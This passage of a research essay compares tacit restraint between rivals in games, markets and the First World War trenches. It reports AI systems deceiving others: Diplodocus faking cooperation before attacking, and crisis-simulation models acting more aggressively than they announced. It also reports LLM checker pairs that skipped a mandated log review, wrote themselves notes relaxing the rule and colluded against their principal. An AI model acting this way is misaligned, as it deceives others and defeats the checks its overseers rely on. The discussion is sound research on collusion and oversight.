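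The starting estimates have to fall within certain ranges. The −12 could have been anything between −15 and about −9.4, and the −5 anything between about −9.4 and 0. Bertrand and colleagues call such estimates optimistic because they are higher than the value of constant fighting. They also observed the move to cooperation in experiments with deep Q-learning.

For adversaries, the shared table is the main weakness of this result, because rival principals are unlikely to let their agents share one.

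### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Agents that learn separately often end up fighting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied programs that repeatedly adjust their own policy in the direction that most improves their expected payoff, treating the rival's policy as fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these programs usually learned to fight in every round. A likely reason is that an untrained rival responds in much the same way to restraint and aggression, so aggression earns a higher payoff at first, and both programs are already fighting by the time either could learn to reciprocate.

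The researchers' alternative, known as LOLA, takes the rival's learning into account. Let θ_A and θ_B stand for the numbers that define the two policies, and V_A for A's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ_A to increase V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA learner changes it to increase

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B),

where Δθ_B is the change that B is about to make to improve its own payoff. That change depends partly on A's policy. If A attacks after B attacks and holds back after B holds back, B improves its payoff by attacking less. A LOLA learner therefore has a reason to reciprocate that an ordinary learner misses.

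Two LOLA learners mostly arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy that begins by holding back and then copies the rival's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, reports that this surprised the method's inventors. LOLA learners also earned more than ordinary learners when the two types played each other, which gives each principal a reason to choose LOLA.

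The basic form of LOLA requires access to the rival's policy, so the resulting restraint is not tacit. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the rival's policy from its moves. These learners still cooperated in a simple grid game, and their restraint fits the definition of tacit.

LOLA learners also played matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. They converged on the one-shot equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads half the time. They reciprocated only in a game where both could gain from it.

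An agent that can shape a rival's learning may extort the rival instead of reaching a fair truce. Dharna and colleagues describe a later method, M-FOS, whose agents learned extortion strategies on their own. An extortioner makes cooperation the rival's best response while keeping most of the benefit for itself.

If both sides try to shape each other, they may also do very badly. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let each learner predict how its opponent would act. In a prisoner's dilemma, learners that also anticipated each other's learning reliably cooperated, even though each game lasted only one round. In Chicken, where giving way is better than a collision but each player wants the other to give way, the same learners sometimes collided, the worst outcome for both. A conflict resembles Chicken when fighting back against an attacker is worse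 than yielding.

Hutter also found that the principals' choice of learning method can itself be a prisoner's dilemma. In another game, each principal did better by choosing LOLA over a gentler method, whatever the other chose, but both would have done better if both had chosen the gentler one. All of Hutter's learners had far more information about their opponents than tacit restraint allows, so these results are better evidence about the difficulty of choosing between several possible truces than about learning from moves alone.

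### Conflict avoidance and borders in simulated worlds

Agents in richer environments sometimes learn to avoid interfering with each other. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents at DeepMind in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast range of games. They saved 13 versions of one agent during its training and played each against all the others, in 1,000 worlds per pairing. The versions had never trained against each other, so any restraint had to come from what they had learned in other games.

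In one test, an agent could score by moving either of two spheres to a certain floor, while the other agent needed one of them somewhere else. Later versions of the agent were more likely to avoid a conflict by choosing the other sphere. This is weak evidence of mutual restraint, because both spheres were equally close and the agent gave up nothing by leaving one alone. Avoiding conflict also did not raise its average score.

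A variant of Chicken provides better evidence, since an agent that cooperates in it gives up the chance to dominate. Later versions of the agent cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate much earlier versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner. The result also fits the analysis of unequal strength, in which the stronger side gains less from an even truce.

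Games in which agents claim land come closer to a conflict over territory. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of simulated environments that includes three Territory games. Players claim walls by painting them, and each wall rewards its owner at random, about once every 100 steps. Players can also fire at each other. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the game and make all of its walls available again, so one successful attack can increase the attacker's rewards for a long time.

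In one of these games, five players start at the edge of a maze that changes every time. Agapiou and colleagues write that to score well, agents need to reach "tacit agreements" quickly about where their borders lie. In another game, each player starts in a separate room, which suggests an obvious peaceful division. A player that invades a neighbour may win a large reward, but it leaves its own room undefended, and others may then invade it. These descriptions of what the games reward don't show how often agents respect a border.

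The ready-made opponents in Territory are more informative about learning. One kind mostly tolerates its neighbours, while another often invades them. The second kind received no special reward for invading, but became aggressive because the researchers trained it alongside agents that received a bonus for firing. Whether an agent learns restraint therefore depends partly on the other agents it trains with.

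An agent may also fake restraint. Diplodocus, which Meta built in 2022, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players can't send messages. Dharna and colleagues quote the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who remembers a game in which Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The orders had no tactical purpose and seemed to be an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra lowered his defences, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. The orders were close to being messages, since they had almost no effect on the board. The story is one player's memory of one game, but it illustrates a risk that is smaller for sellers. A seller that trusts a false signal usually loses a few periods of profit, while a player that lowers its defences may lose the whole game.

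### Language models in simulated crises

Language models have often escalated in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models act as national decision-makers, who could send messages, make trade agreements, or launch cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated significantly early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. Rivera and colleagues report that the model that escalated most was the only one not trained with human feedback.

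Escalation varies with the model and with how the dispute is framed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers more than 108,000 actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Kimi K2.6 escalated most and Claude Opus 4.7 least, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of two-sided crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and territory shifted towards the side that acted more aggressively. A side won outright if it gained a large enough lead.

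At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent became less aggressive in the next turn only 25% of the time. Retaliation therefore rarely led back to restraint, whereas prices in the Q-learning experiments usually recovered soon after a punishment.

These agents could exchange messages. In each turn, a model announced an intended action and chose an actual one, and its rival saw the announcement before the next turn. About 70% of the announcements were accurate. Claude was usually honest when little was at stake, but once it was using or threatening nuclear weapons, it mostly acted more aggressively than it had announced. Because the models could announce their intentions, any restraint in these games would not have been tacit. The models also escalated despite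 having this way to coordinate.

This is weak evidence against tacit restraint between adversaries, because the simulation lacks several conditions that the argument requires. Territory decided the winner, and one side's gain was the other's loss, so a truce could not improve both sides' positions on that measure, although fighting did wear down both sides' forces. Most games ended in an outright victory, often within a few dozen turns. The models could consult a record of earlier turns but had no earlier games to learn from.

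Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. This fits the idea that restraint depends on expecting the game to continue, but Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also involved different crises. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from training with human feedback. If so, the model was already disposed to restraint before the game began, and the other models exploited this.

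Payne also built misattribution into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action and disclosed the accident only to that model. Accidents happened in 86% of games. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit this. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choice.

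The only game without tactical nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. Using the same model on both sides can't fully explain this restraint, since two copies of Claude reached a nuclear confrontation by turn 4 and a knockout by turn 7. It is also unclear whether both copies of GPT-5.2 benefited from holding back, because one slowly lost territory throughout the game.

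## Tacit restraint between human enemies

The best-documented case of enemies who held back without an agreement comes from the trenches of the First World War. Between major battles, German soldiers and the British and French soldiers opposite them often avoided killing each other, although their commanders wanted constant aggression. One British staff officer was astonished to see Germans walking about within rifle range while the British took no notice. Contemporaries called this "live and let live".

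The British sociologist Tony Ashworth described tacit restraint between enemy soldiers in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), using diaries, letters and reminiscences from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's history to argue that reciprocity can produce restraint even between antagonists.

Quiet sectors met most of the conditions for restraint between adversaries. The front barely moved, so the same units faced each other for long periods, 100 to 400 yards apart. Axelrod treats the battalion, about 1,000 men, as the player. A battalion was large enough that the enemy could hold it responsible for any fire from its stretch of trench, and small enough to control its own men. It also couldn't win the war by surprising the battalion opposite.

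Even so, Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, according to Northcott and Alexandrova's *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (2015).

### Meals, rain and rations

The earliest truces may have begun with mealtimes. In November 1914, a British non-commissioned officer noticed that the front was quiet after dark, when parties of soldiers went back to fetch rations, and supposed that the Germans were doing the same. After a couple of quiet nights, the British parties were laughing and talking on the way back.

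Bad weather had a similar effect. Heavy rain made serious attacks almost impossible, so both sides stopped shooting, and sometimes they didn't start again when the weather improved. The pause counts as mutual restraint only after attacking became worthwhile again.

Soldiers arranged some early truces explicitly, by shouting or signalling, and in one sector they set aside 8 to 9 in the morning for "private business". Headquarters easily suppressed these truces by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions. Tacit restraint was harder to stop. In the summer of 1915, a soldier wrote that it would be easy to shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts. The British mostly left it alone, because the Germans could do the same to them.

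Once a truce existed, it could grow as soldiers extended a quiet hour to several, tried other kinds of restraint, and copied neighbouring units.

### Harmless fire and limited retaliation

Soldiers on both sides kept firing during many truces, but in ways that did little damage. Some German guns were so regular in their targets, timing and number of rounds that a British colonel could predict where the next shell would land, and when, to the minute. The British "evening gun" always fired at the same spot at seven o'clock, and a few curious Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst.

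Other displays showed that restraint wasn't weakness. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, and artillery crews placed a few accurate shots to show how much damage they could do. A shot at a wall has almost no direct effect on either side's payoff, so it is closer to a message than to an ordinary move. Many of the truces were therefore less tacit than the restraint between pricing programs, even where nobody spoke.

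Soldiers often answered a breach with two or three times as much force. One British officer said his men never used rifle grenades unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because three came back for every one they fired. If both sides had always returned three for one, a single grenade would have brought 3 in reply, then 9, then 27.

Axelrod suggests two reasons why these exchanges seldom kept escalating. The side that began one might accept the heavier reply without trying to outdo it, and many shots missed. For example, if each side fires three shells for every enemy shell that does damage, and only one shell in four does any, 16 shells bring 12 in reply, then 9, and the exchange dies out. If half the shells do damage, 16 bring 24, then 36, and the exchange keeps growing.

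The frequent small attacks don't fit the simplest explanation of the truces, that both sides played tit-for-tat, copying the enemy's last move. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, points out that two tit-for-tat players should never attack, and that a single attack should set off endless retaliation. If A fires once by mistake, B fires in the next round while A holds back, then A fires while B holds back, and so on.

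In the trenches, limited attacks and reprisals continued without escalating. Seiyama argues that the soldiers followed more forgiving strategies. A tolerant side leaves some attacks unanswered, and a contrite one accepts retaliation for its own breach without hitting back. Seiyama also argues that the soldiers used their moves to exchange messages, which helped keep the relationship going.

### Reliefs and gunners

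About every eight days, a battalion changed places with another one behind the line. The newcomers had no history with the enemy, which could have ended a truce, but the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to them. One experienced soldier told a newcomer, "You leave 'im alone; 'e'll leave you alone."

Frozen pricing programs lost most of their restraint when researchers gave them new partners. The battalions could avoid this loss because newcomers learned the rules from their own side before they had to deal with the enemy. The truce could remain tacit between the armies even though soldiers discussed it freely within their own.

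The artillery was a more persistent problem because gunners were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry and so had less reason to keep the peace. The infantry tried to win over the artillery's forward observers, and a German gunner recalled gifts of food. The enemy's guns were hard to reach, so when they shelled the infantry, the infantry persuaded its own gunners to shell the enemy infantry, who would then press their artillery to stop. Northcott and Alexandrova note that, in Ashworth's account, this worked better than attacking the guns directly.

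### Deceiving headquarters

Regular, inaccurate fire also protected the soldiers from their own commanders, because it looked like fighting from a distance even though the enemy knew it was harmless. A senior officer could easily check whether men had left their trenches in a major attack, but not whether a rifleman was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land.

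Raids were much harder to fake. Between ten and 200 men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it. A successful raid produced prisoners, and a failed one produced casualties. The two sides couldn't stage a raid together, because they could not trade prisoners or bodies the way a unit could save up wire. Ashworth retells a trench fighter's short story about an exception, in which a British soldier visits the Germans and offers money and a stray dog in return for a volunteer prisoner. The Germans refuse, but give the British the body of a soldier who has just died, on condition that he receives a decent burial. The British deliver the body to headquarters and report a raid that never took place.

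According to Axelrod, hundreds of small raids destroyed the truces. After each raid, neither side knew when or how the next attack would come. Headquarters also decided how large the reply should be, so soldiers could no longer let an exchange die down. Commanders had not planned this effect, and the British began the raids partly to show their French allies that they were doing their share.

Raids were one of several causes of the truces' breakdown. According to Ashworth, tunnelling under enemy trenches also disrupted truces, and many others broke down because of tensions within one army, especially between front-line troops and the rest. Northcott and Alexandrova stress that most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased.

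### Did the soldiers want to shoot?

Axelrod treats the truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the short run, each side would do better by damaging the enemy, whatever the enemy did, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous if headquarters ordered a major battle. But both sides preferred quiet to constant losses, and repeated contact made restraint possible because each could punish the other's attacks.

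The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), disputes that soldiers had a short-term reason to shoot. He argues that shooting was risky whether or not the enemy was shooting too. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005), he says that a shot reveals where it came from and the enemy may fire back at that spot. If he is right, restraint needs no special explanation, and the puzzle is how commanders got their men to fight.

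Gelman later wrote on the website Good Authority that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in 1986. Her review, *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, quotes Ashworth's statement that "aggression and survival were inversely related". Gelman also admits that he has no special knowledge of the war and relied on the same history as Axelrod.

If Gelman is right, many of the truces weren't mutual restraint in the sense used here, because holding back was already each soldier's best one-shot action. The same was true of the two shops that had almost run out of stock.

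Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino (2026) offer a third reading in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime*. They assume that a soldier prefers to hold back if the enemy does, but to fire if the enemy fires, which game theorists call an assurance game.

| Reading | Best one-shot action if the enemy holds back | Best one-shot action if the enemy fires |
|---|---|---|
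| Axelrod | Fire | Fire |
| Gelman | Hold back | Hold back |
| Becchetti and colleagues | Hold back | Fire |

Their model also includes a penalty, e, that commanders impose on soldiers who hold back. Suppose a soldier gets 4 if both sides hold back, 3 for firing at a passive enemy, 1 if both fire and 0 for holding back under fire. If a share p of the enemy holds back, holding back is better when

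4p − e > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > (1 + e)/2.

Without a penalty for holding back, a truce spreads once more than half the soldiers hold back. With a penalty of 0.5, the share must exceed 75%. If the penalty is greater than 1, the truce collapses even if everyone starts by holding back, because a soldier who fires at a passive enemy loses only 1, getting a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Becchetti and colleagues haven't fitted this theoretical model to historical data.

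The raids don't settle which reading is correct, because a large enough penalty for restraint also ends it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and permanent retaliation, a penalty of e raises the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.5 to (2 + e)/4. Once the penalty reaches 2, no player that discounts the future will hold back.

The soldiers' fear of reprisals is more informative. If firing had always been the worse choice, the snipers would have had little need to demonstrate their aim on cottage walls. The restraint in shelling the ration road is also hard to explain by exposure alone, since guns far behind the front could hit it at little immediate risk. Gelman's account probably fits rifle fire best, while Axelrod's works better for artillery and grenades.

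The dispute depends partly on how long a round lasts. If a round is a single shot, return fire a minute later is retaliation, as Axelrod's account requires. Gelman's description fits if a round is a whole day, because the same return fire is then part of the immediate danger of shooting.

Northcott and Alexandrova object more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to Ashworth's history. It doesn't explain why truces arose in some sectors and not others, whereas Ashworth found that they occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite units. The soldiers already understood reciprocity and the need for a credible threat. This is a fair criticism of the model as an explanation, especially since constant fighting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, but it doesn't cast doubt on reciprocity itself, which both Ashworth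 and the soldiers took for granted.

### Limits that both sides can recognise

Enemies who can't talk must also settle on what to refrain from. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem as tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The only special merit of these answers was that each person could expect the other to think of them. Such a choice is now called a focal point.

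Limits in war can work in the same way. In the Korean War, American bombers attacked targets up to the Yalu River, the border with China, but generally not beyond it. A river is a conspicuous place to stop, while a line 15 miles north of it would have been hard to guess and easy to dispute. Schelling similarly argued that "no gas" is a clear rule, while "some gas" leaves both sides wondering how much, where and against whom. In the trenches, the dinner hour and the first Christmas were probably conspicuous times to stop fighting.

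This helps explain how players choose among many possible equilibria, which the folk theorem leaves open. But it assumes that the rivals find the same things obvious. A table-based Q-learner attaches no meaning to a river or a round number. Language models may attach meaning to them because they learned from human writing, and the pricing agents that settled at 2.00 may have done so because it is a round number.

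The clearest case between states comes from the Second World War, when Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. One explanation is fear of retaliation. Another is that gas was of little use to armies that wanted to advance quickly, so they gave up little by holding back. A third is moral revulsion, together with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war.

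Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia and Japan's in China suggest that revulsion and law were not enough by themselves. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, which supports the retaliation explanation. However, gas is also more effective against troops without good protection, so these cases don't rule out the second explanation. The restraint was also not fully tacit, because the Protocol had already prohibited gas in writing and Allied leaders publicly threatened to retaliate.

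Axelrod hoped that the same logic would apply to the Cold War, and in a shorter version of the book's argument he suggests that American and Soviet arms control could develop tacitly, provided each side detected violations quickly. In a review, Gowa raises a difficulty, citing work by Downs, Rocke and Siverson. A government may prefer an arms race to mutual restraint if domestic support for weapons is strong enough, and reciprocity then has no shared gain to protect.

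### What the soldiers brought with them

Axelrod claims that players don't need to be rational to develop reciprocity, because trial and error or blind selection can be enough. The trenches are weak evidence for this, since Axelrod also describes the soldiers' adaptation as deliberate and based on thought as well as experience. The soldier who wrote about the ration road could foresee what would happen if his side shelled it, while a Q-learner has to attack, usually many times, to learn the consequences.

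The soldiers could also understand the enemy by analogy with themselves. They knew that the Germans ate, got wet and wanted to live, so even before they tried restraint, they had reason to expect the Germans to return it. Fear of death made the danger of fighting obvious. A learning program has no such fear unless its developers penalize losses in its reward, and a program that restarts after every defeat may treat destruction as just another bad result.

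In the foreword to Axelrod's *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter points out that the programs in Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments had no empathy, which he considers a key source of human cooperation. Restraint in the trenches seems to have created some empathy between enemies. When German shells landed near British and German soldiers standing in the open, a Saxon climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod interprets such incidents as a change in the payoffs themselves, because each side had begun to care what happened to the other. Raiding changed the payoffs in the opposite direction, as soldiers came to feel obliged to avenge dead comrades.

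## Who gains and who loses when rivals hold back

Whether restraint between rivals is welcome depends on who gains and who loses from it. When pricing programs stop undercutting each other, their owners earn more and their customers pay more. Soldiers who stopped shooting at each other showed similar restraint, but they saved their own lives and defied their commanders.

### A test with three kinds of party

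The test has three steps:

1. List the agents, their principals, and any outsiders the rivalry affects.
2. Compare each party's position under restraint with its position if the agents fought as they otherwise would.
3. Ask who ought to benefit from the rivalry. Restraint is collusion if it leaves any of these people worse off, and de-escalation if it doesn't.

In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, restraint typically raised the price from 1.47 to about 1.78. According to the demand formula, each seller gains about 0.10 per period, or 0.20 for the two together. Buyers lose more than that, about 0.27, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up. This restraint is collusion, because buyers ought to benefit when sellers compete.

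The third step is necessary because somebody nearly always loses from peace. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a general mathematical definition of collusion between learning agents. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, express it in terms of payoffs. Let π stand for the players' original strategies, π′ for their new ones, and U for a player's payoff. A group colludes if

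U(π′) > U(π) for every member, and U(π′) < U(π) for everyone else.

This condition requires neither secrecy nor intent, so it can apply even to a Q-learner. But it covers only the players in the game, so two sellers in a model without customers have no one to collude against. The condition can also be too broad. If the only other player is an arms dealer, two armies that make peace count as colluding, because they gain and the dealer loses. The third step of the test avoids this result, since the armies weren't fighting for the dealer's benefit, but people may disagree about whom a rivalry ought to benefit.

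Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including agents that never had a reason to compete. The term "mutual restraint" excludes those agents. The definition in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires secret coordination, which may be tacit, that breaks the system designer's intended rules. That definition suits an online platform better than two independent sellers, who have no common designer.

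The losers can also be other agents. Zeng and Rudzicz used Liar's Bar, a four-player card game in which players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Two allies who never challenge each other's bluffs gain at the expense of the other two players. Zeng and Rudzicz offered language models a secret way to form such an alliance, either a private channel or a shared hint, and described it as unfair to the others. Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. These alliances weren't tacit, because they began with an invitation.

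### When both agents serve the same principal

Rival agents may work for opposed principals, such as two states or two firms, each of which wants its own agent to do well. They may also work for a shared principal, who sets them against each other to learn something. For example, two debaters might argue opposite sides of a question, two checkers might review each other's work, or an attacker might test a defender in a security exercise. Hammond and colleagues point out that many promising methods for making AI safe depend on such agents not cooperating.

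The attack game from the discussion of adversaries shows how a shared principal's interests can differ from its agents' interests. A lone attacker earns 3 and its victim loses 6, while each side loses 3 if both attack. Suppose one company runs both agents, and each attack exposes a weakness the company values finding at 5.

| | Agents' payoffs | Value of exposed weaknesses | Company's gain if it also bears the agents' losses |
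|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One attacks | 3, −6 | 5 | 2 |
| Both attack | −3, −3 | 10 | 4 |

Each attack lowers the two agents' combined payoff by 3. The 4 that the attacker takes doesn't change the total, because it comes from the other agent. The company therefore does best when both attack, as long as each exposed weakness is worth more than 3. The company's gain isn't part of the agents' payoffs, so they still prefer mutual restraint and can sustain it when δ is at least 0.5.

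A shared principal sets both agents' rewards, so it can change those payoffs. If the company adds a bonus b for each attack, restraint requires δ ≥ (3 + b)/6. A bonus of 2 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.83. With a bonus of 3, mutual attack is no worse for the agents than mutual restraint, so they gain nothing from a truce. The bonus costs the company nothing in training because it is only a number. But agents that earn a bonus for every attack may keep exploiting the same weakness without exposing new ones.

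### Two checkers that stop checking

In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang studied a problem facing a principal whose agents work together. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment and analyses its published records. Two language-model agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task, such as looking for a bug in some code, and then accept or reject each other's work.

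Under the rule, an agent may accept the other agent's work only after receiving the complete log of it. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the rule always requires rejection. Afterwards, the agents earn 10 points each time one of them accepts correct work or rejects faulty work. Each agent then writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

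When Luo and colleagues ran the game, the agents' work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting unseen work earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule and rejects unseen work usually learns afterwards that its verdict was wrong.

Across ten models, 93.6% of pairs eventually accepted each other's work without checking the log, though none did so in the first episode. On a subset of ten task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents skipped the check ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Luo and colleagues argue that the temptation to skip it grows with competence, because a reviewer who rejects everything is wrong more often when the work is better. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern. It gave the most correct answers, and both agents skipped the check in 82% of episodes. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the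 highest rate, gave fewer correct answers than most of the other models, so competence can't be the whole explanation.

Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that were rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 64% of the time after writing a note that relaxed the rule, compared with 11% after other notes.

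All these pairs could send messages, so none of them meets the strict definition of tacit. Some went further and made an explicit agreement. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, examined 45 pairs that had begun to accept each other's work in a version of the same game:

| Model | Explicit agreement | No explicit agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5 | 10 |

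In one Gemini pair, an agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The 36 pairs without an agreement came closer to tacit behaviour, but they still exchanged summaries of their work, which may have made acceptance look more reasonable. A cleaner test would give the agents no message channel.

The reward seems to have started the behaviour. Cahyono also ran 45 pairs for ten episodes without any reward, and the two agents in a pair never both accepted in the same episode. Pairs that had formed the habit often kept it after the reward ended.

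These pairs collude in the sense that both agents earn more while their principal loses a check it wanted. But this isn't mutual restraint as defined here, because accepting is each agent's best one-shot action whatever the other does, so neither has to resist a temptation or threaten the other. The principal could turn the game into a contest by rewarding reviewers for finding faults and penalising agents whose faults they find, in which case going easy on each other would require restraint.

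How much the principal loses depends on how harmful it is to accept faulty work. Accepting everything is better than rejecting everything unless accepting a faulty piece does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as accepting a correct piece does good. A principal that can tolerate some faults might therefore prefer agents that ignore this impossible rule. But it still loses information, because an acceptance no longer shows that anyone checked the work.

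### Four cases compared

| Case | Agents | Principals | Outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Earn more | Both owners gain | Customers lose | Collusion |
| Rival militaries | Suffer fewer losses | Both states usually gain | Civilians usually gain, but a third country may lose | Usually de-escalation |
| Trench soldiers | Suffer fewer deaths | Both commands lose control over the fighting | Soldiers' families gain, and the effect on other civilians is unclear | Disputed |
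| Mutual checkers | Earn more | The shared principal loses a check | Users may receive faulty work | Collusion |

A truce between militaries can harm outsiders if it frees both sides to attack someone else. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in 1939 and then both invaded Poland. That pact was explicit, but a tacit truce could free forces in the same way.

The trench truces are harder to classify. If the war was supposed to benefit the governments fighting it, a truce that set back one government's war aims was collusion against that government. But a quiet sector that weakened Britain's position relative to Germany's also strengthened Germany's, so the two governments couldn't both lose by that measure, although both lost control over their own troops. The test identifies these losses but can't determine whether a general's loss of control should count as much as a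 soldier's life.

### Against the principal's intentions

Restraint can go against a principal's intentions by violating the principal's instruction, defeating its purpose, or breaching limits that bind the principal, such as the law, even if the principal never mentioned them.

Suppose an owner tells a pricing agent only to maximise profit, and the agent settles into tacit restraint with a rival. The agent has followed the instruction and probably served the owner's purpose, unless the owner also wanted something unstated, such as a reputation for low prices. It may not have breached any legal limit either, because competition law mostly allows tacit restraint. The customers still lose, and making the agent more obedient wouldn't help them, because it already did what its owner wanted.

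If the agent instead sends its rival a message proposing a price, it still follows the instruction and may still earn the owner more money. But price-fixing is illegal, and the owner could face prosecution. Few owners who say "maximise profit" want the agent to commit crimes to do it, so this agent has gone against the owner's intentions in the third sense.

According to Cahyono, the mutual checkers' prompt told them to maximise reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". They violated that instruction and defeated its purpose, which was to have someone check the work. The soldiers also disobeyed their orders and defeated their commanders' purpose of wearing down the enemy.

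An instruction can also lead to restraint that its writer didn't expect. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two agents based on Google's Gemini run firms that each made the same two products. Neither of the prompts they tested mentioned dividing the market. When the agents were told to produce efficiently, each firm had taken over a different product after two rounds, but when they were told to dominate the competition, they had only partly divided the products by the fifth round.

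This was a small test with ten rounds per prompt. Jain and Kiran call the result anti-competitive, but they don't report whether customers would have paid more. Specialisation can also reduce costs, so the three-party test can't show whether this was collusion.

### Is less conflict always better?

Fighting uses up and destroys resources, so restraint can be an improvement. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and lets its user choose later. If many assistants did this, restaurants would lose business and other diners would find no tables. Hammond and colleagues also cite GovSim, a test in which language models share a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time, and when they did exhaust it, taking less would have left more for everyone.

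Other rivalries protect outsiders. Competition between sellers keeps prices down, and two political parties may expose each other's corruption. If the parties tacitly stop, politicians on both sides are safer but voters are worse off.

The attack game suggests weighing what an attack destroys or uses up, c + d, against its value to everyone outside the fight. The attack does more good than harm overall if that value is greater. A price cut destroys very little, since it mainly moves money from sellers to buyers, while an artillery barrage destroys a great deal and may protect nobody. Less conflict is therefore not always better, though it is sensible to start by assuming it is when fighting is very destructive.

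Adding up gains and losses can hide an unfair distribution. A security exercise that shuts down a hospital's computers might be worthwhile for the software company but seriously harm patients. The balance can also shift over time. A price war helps customers at first, but if it drives one seller out of business, the survivor may raise prices above their original level.

### Can diverse systems keep each other honest?

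A shared principal could try to design a group of agents so that collusion is impractical. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his early work on nanotechnology, defends this approach in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler argues that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust individually, by having some propose answers and others look for faults. The argument first appeared in Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which contrasts two sets of conditions:

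| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The scheme survives some defections | One defection ruins the scheme |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions with visible moves | Single decisions with little visibility |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of it |

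Drexler thinks the conditions on the right are practical and often useful for other reasons. Developers already have reasons to use several critics, any one of which might expose a false answer. They can also give a fixed model each problem separately, with no record of earlier ones, so it can't retaliate for past behaviour.

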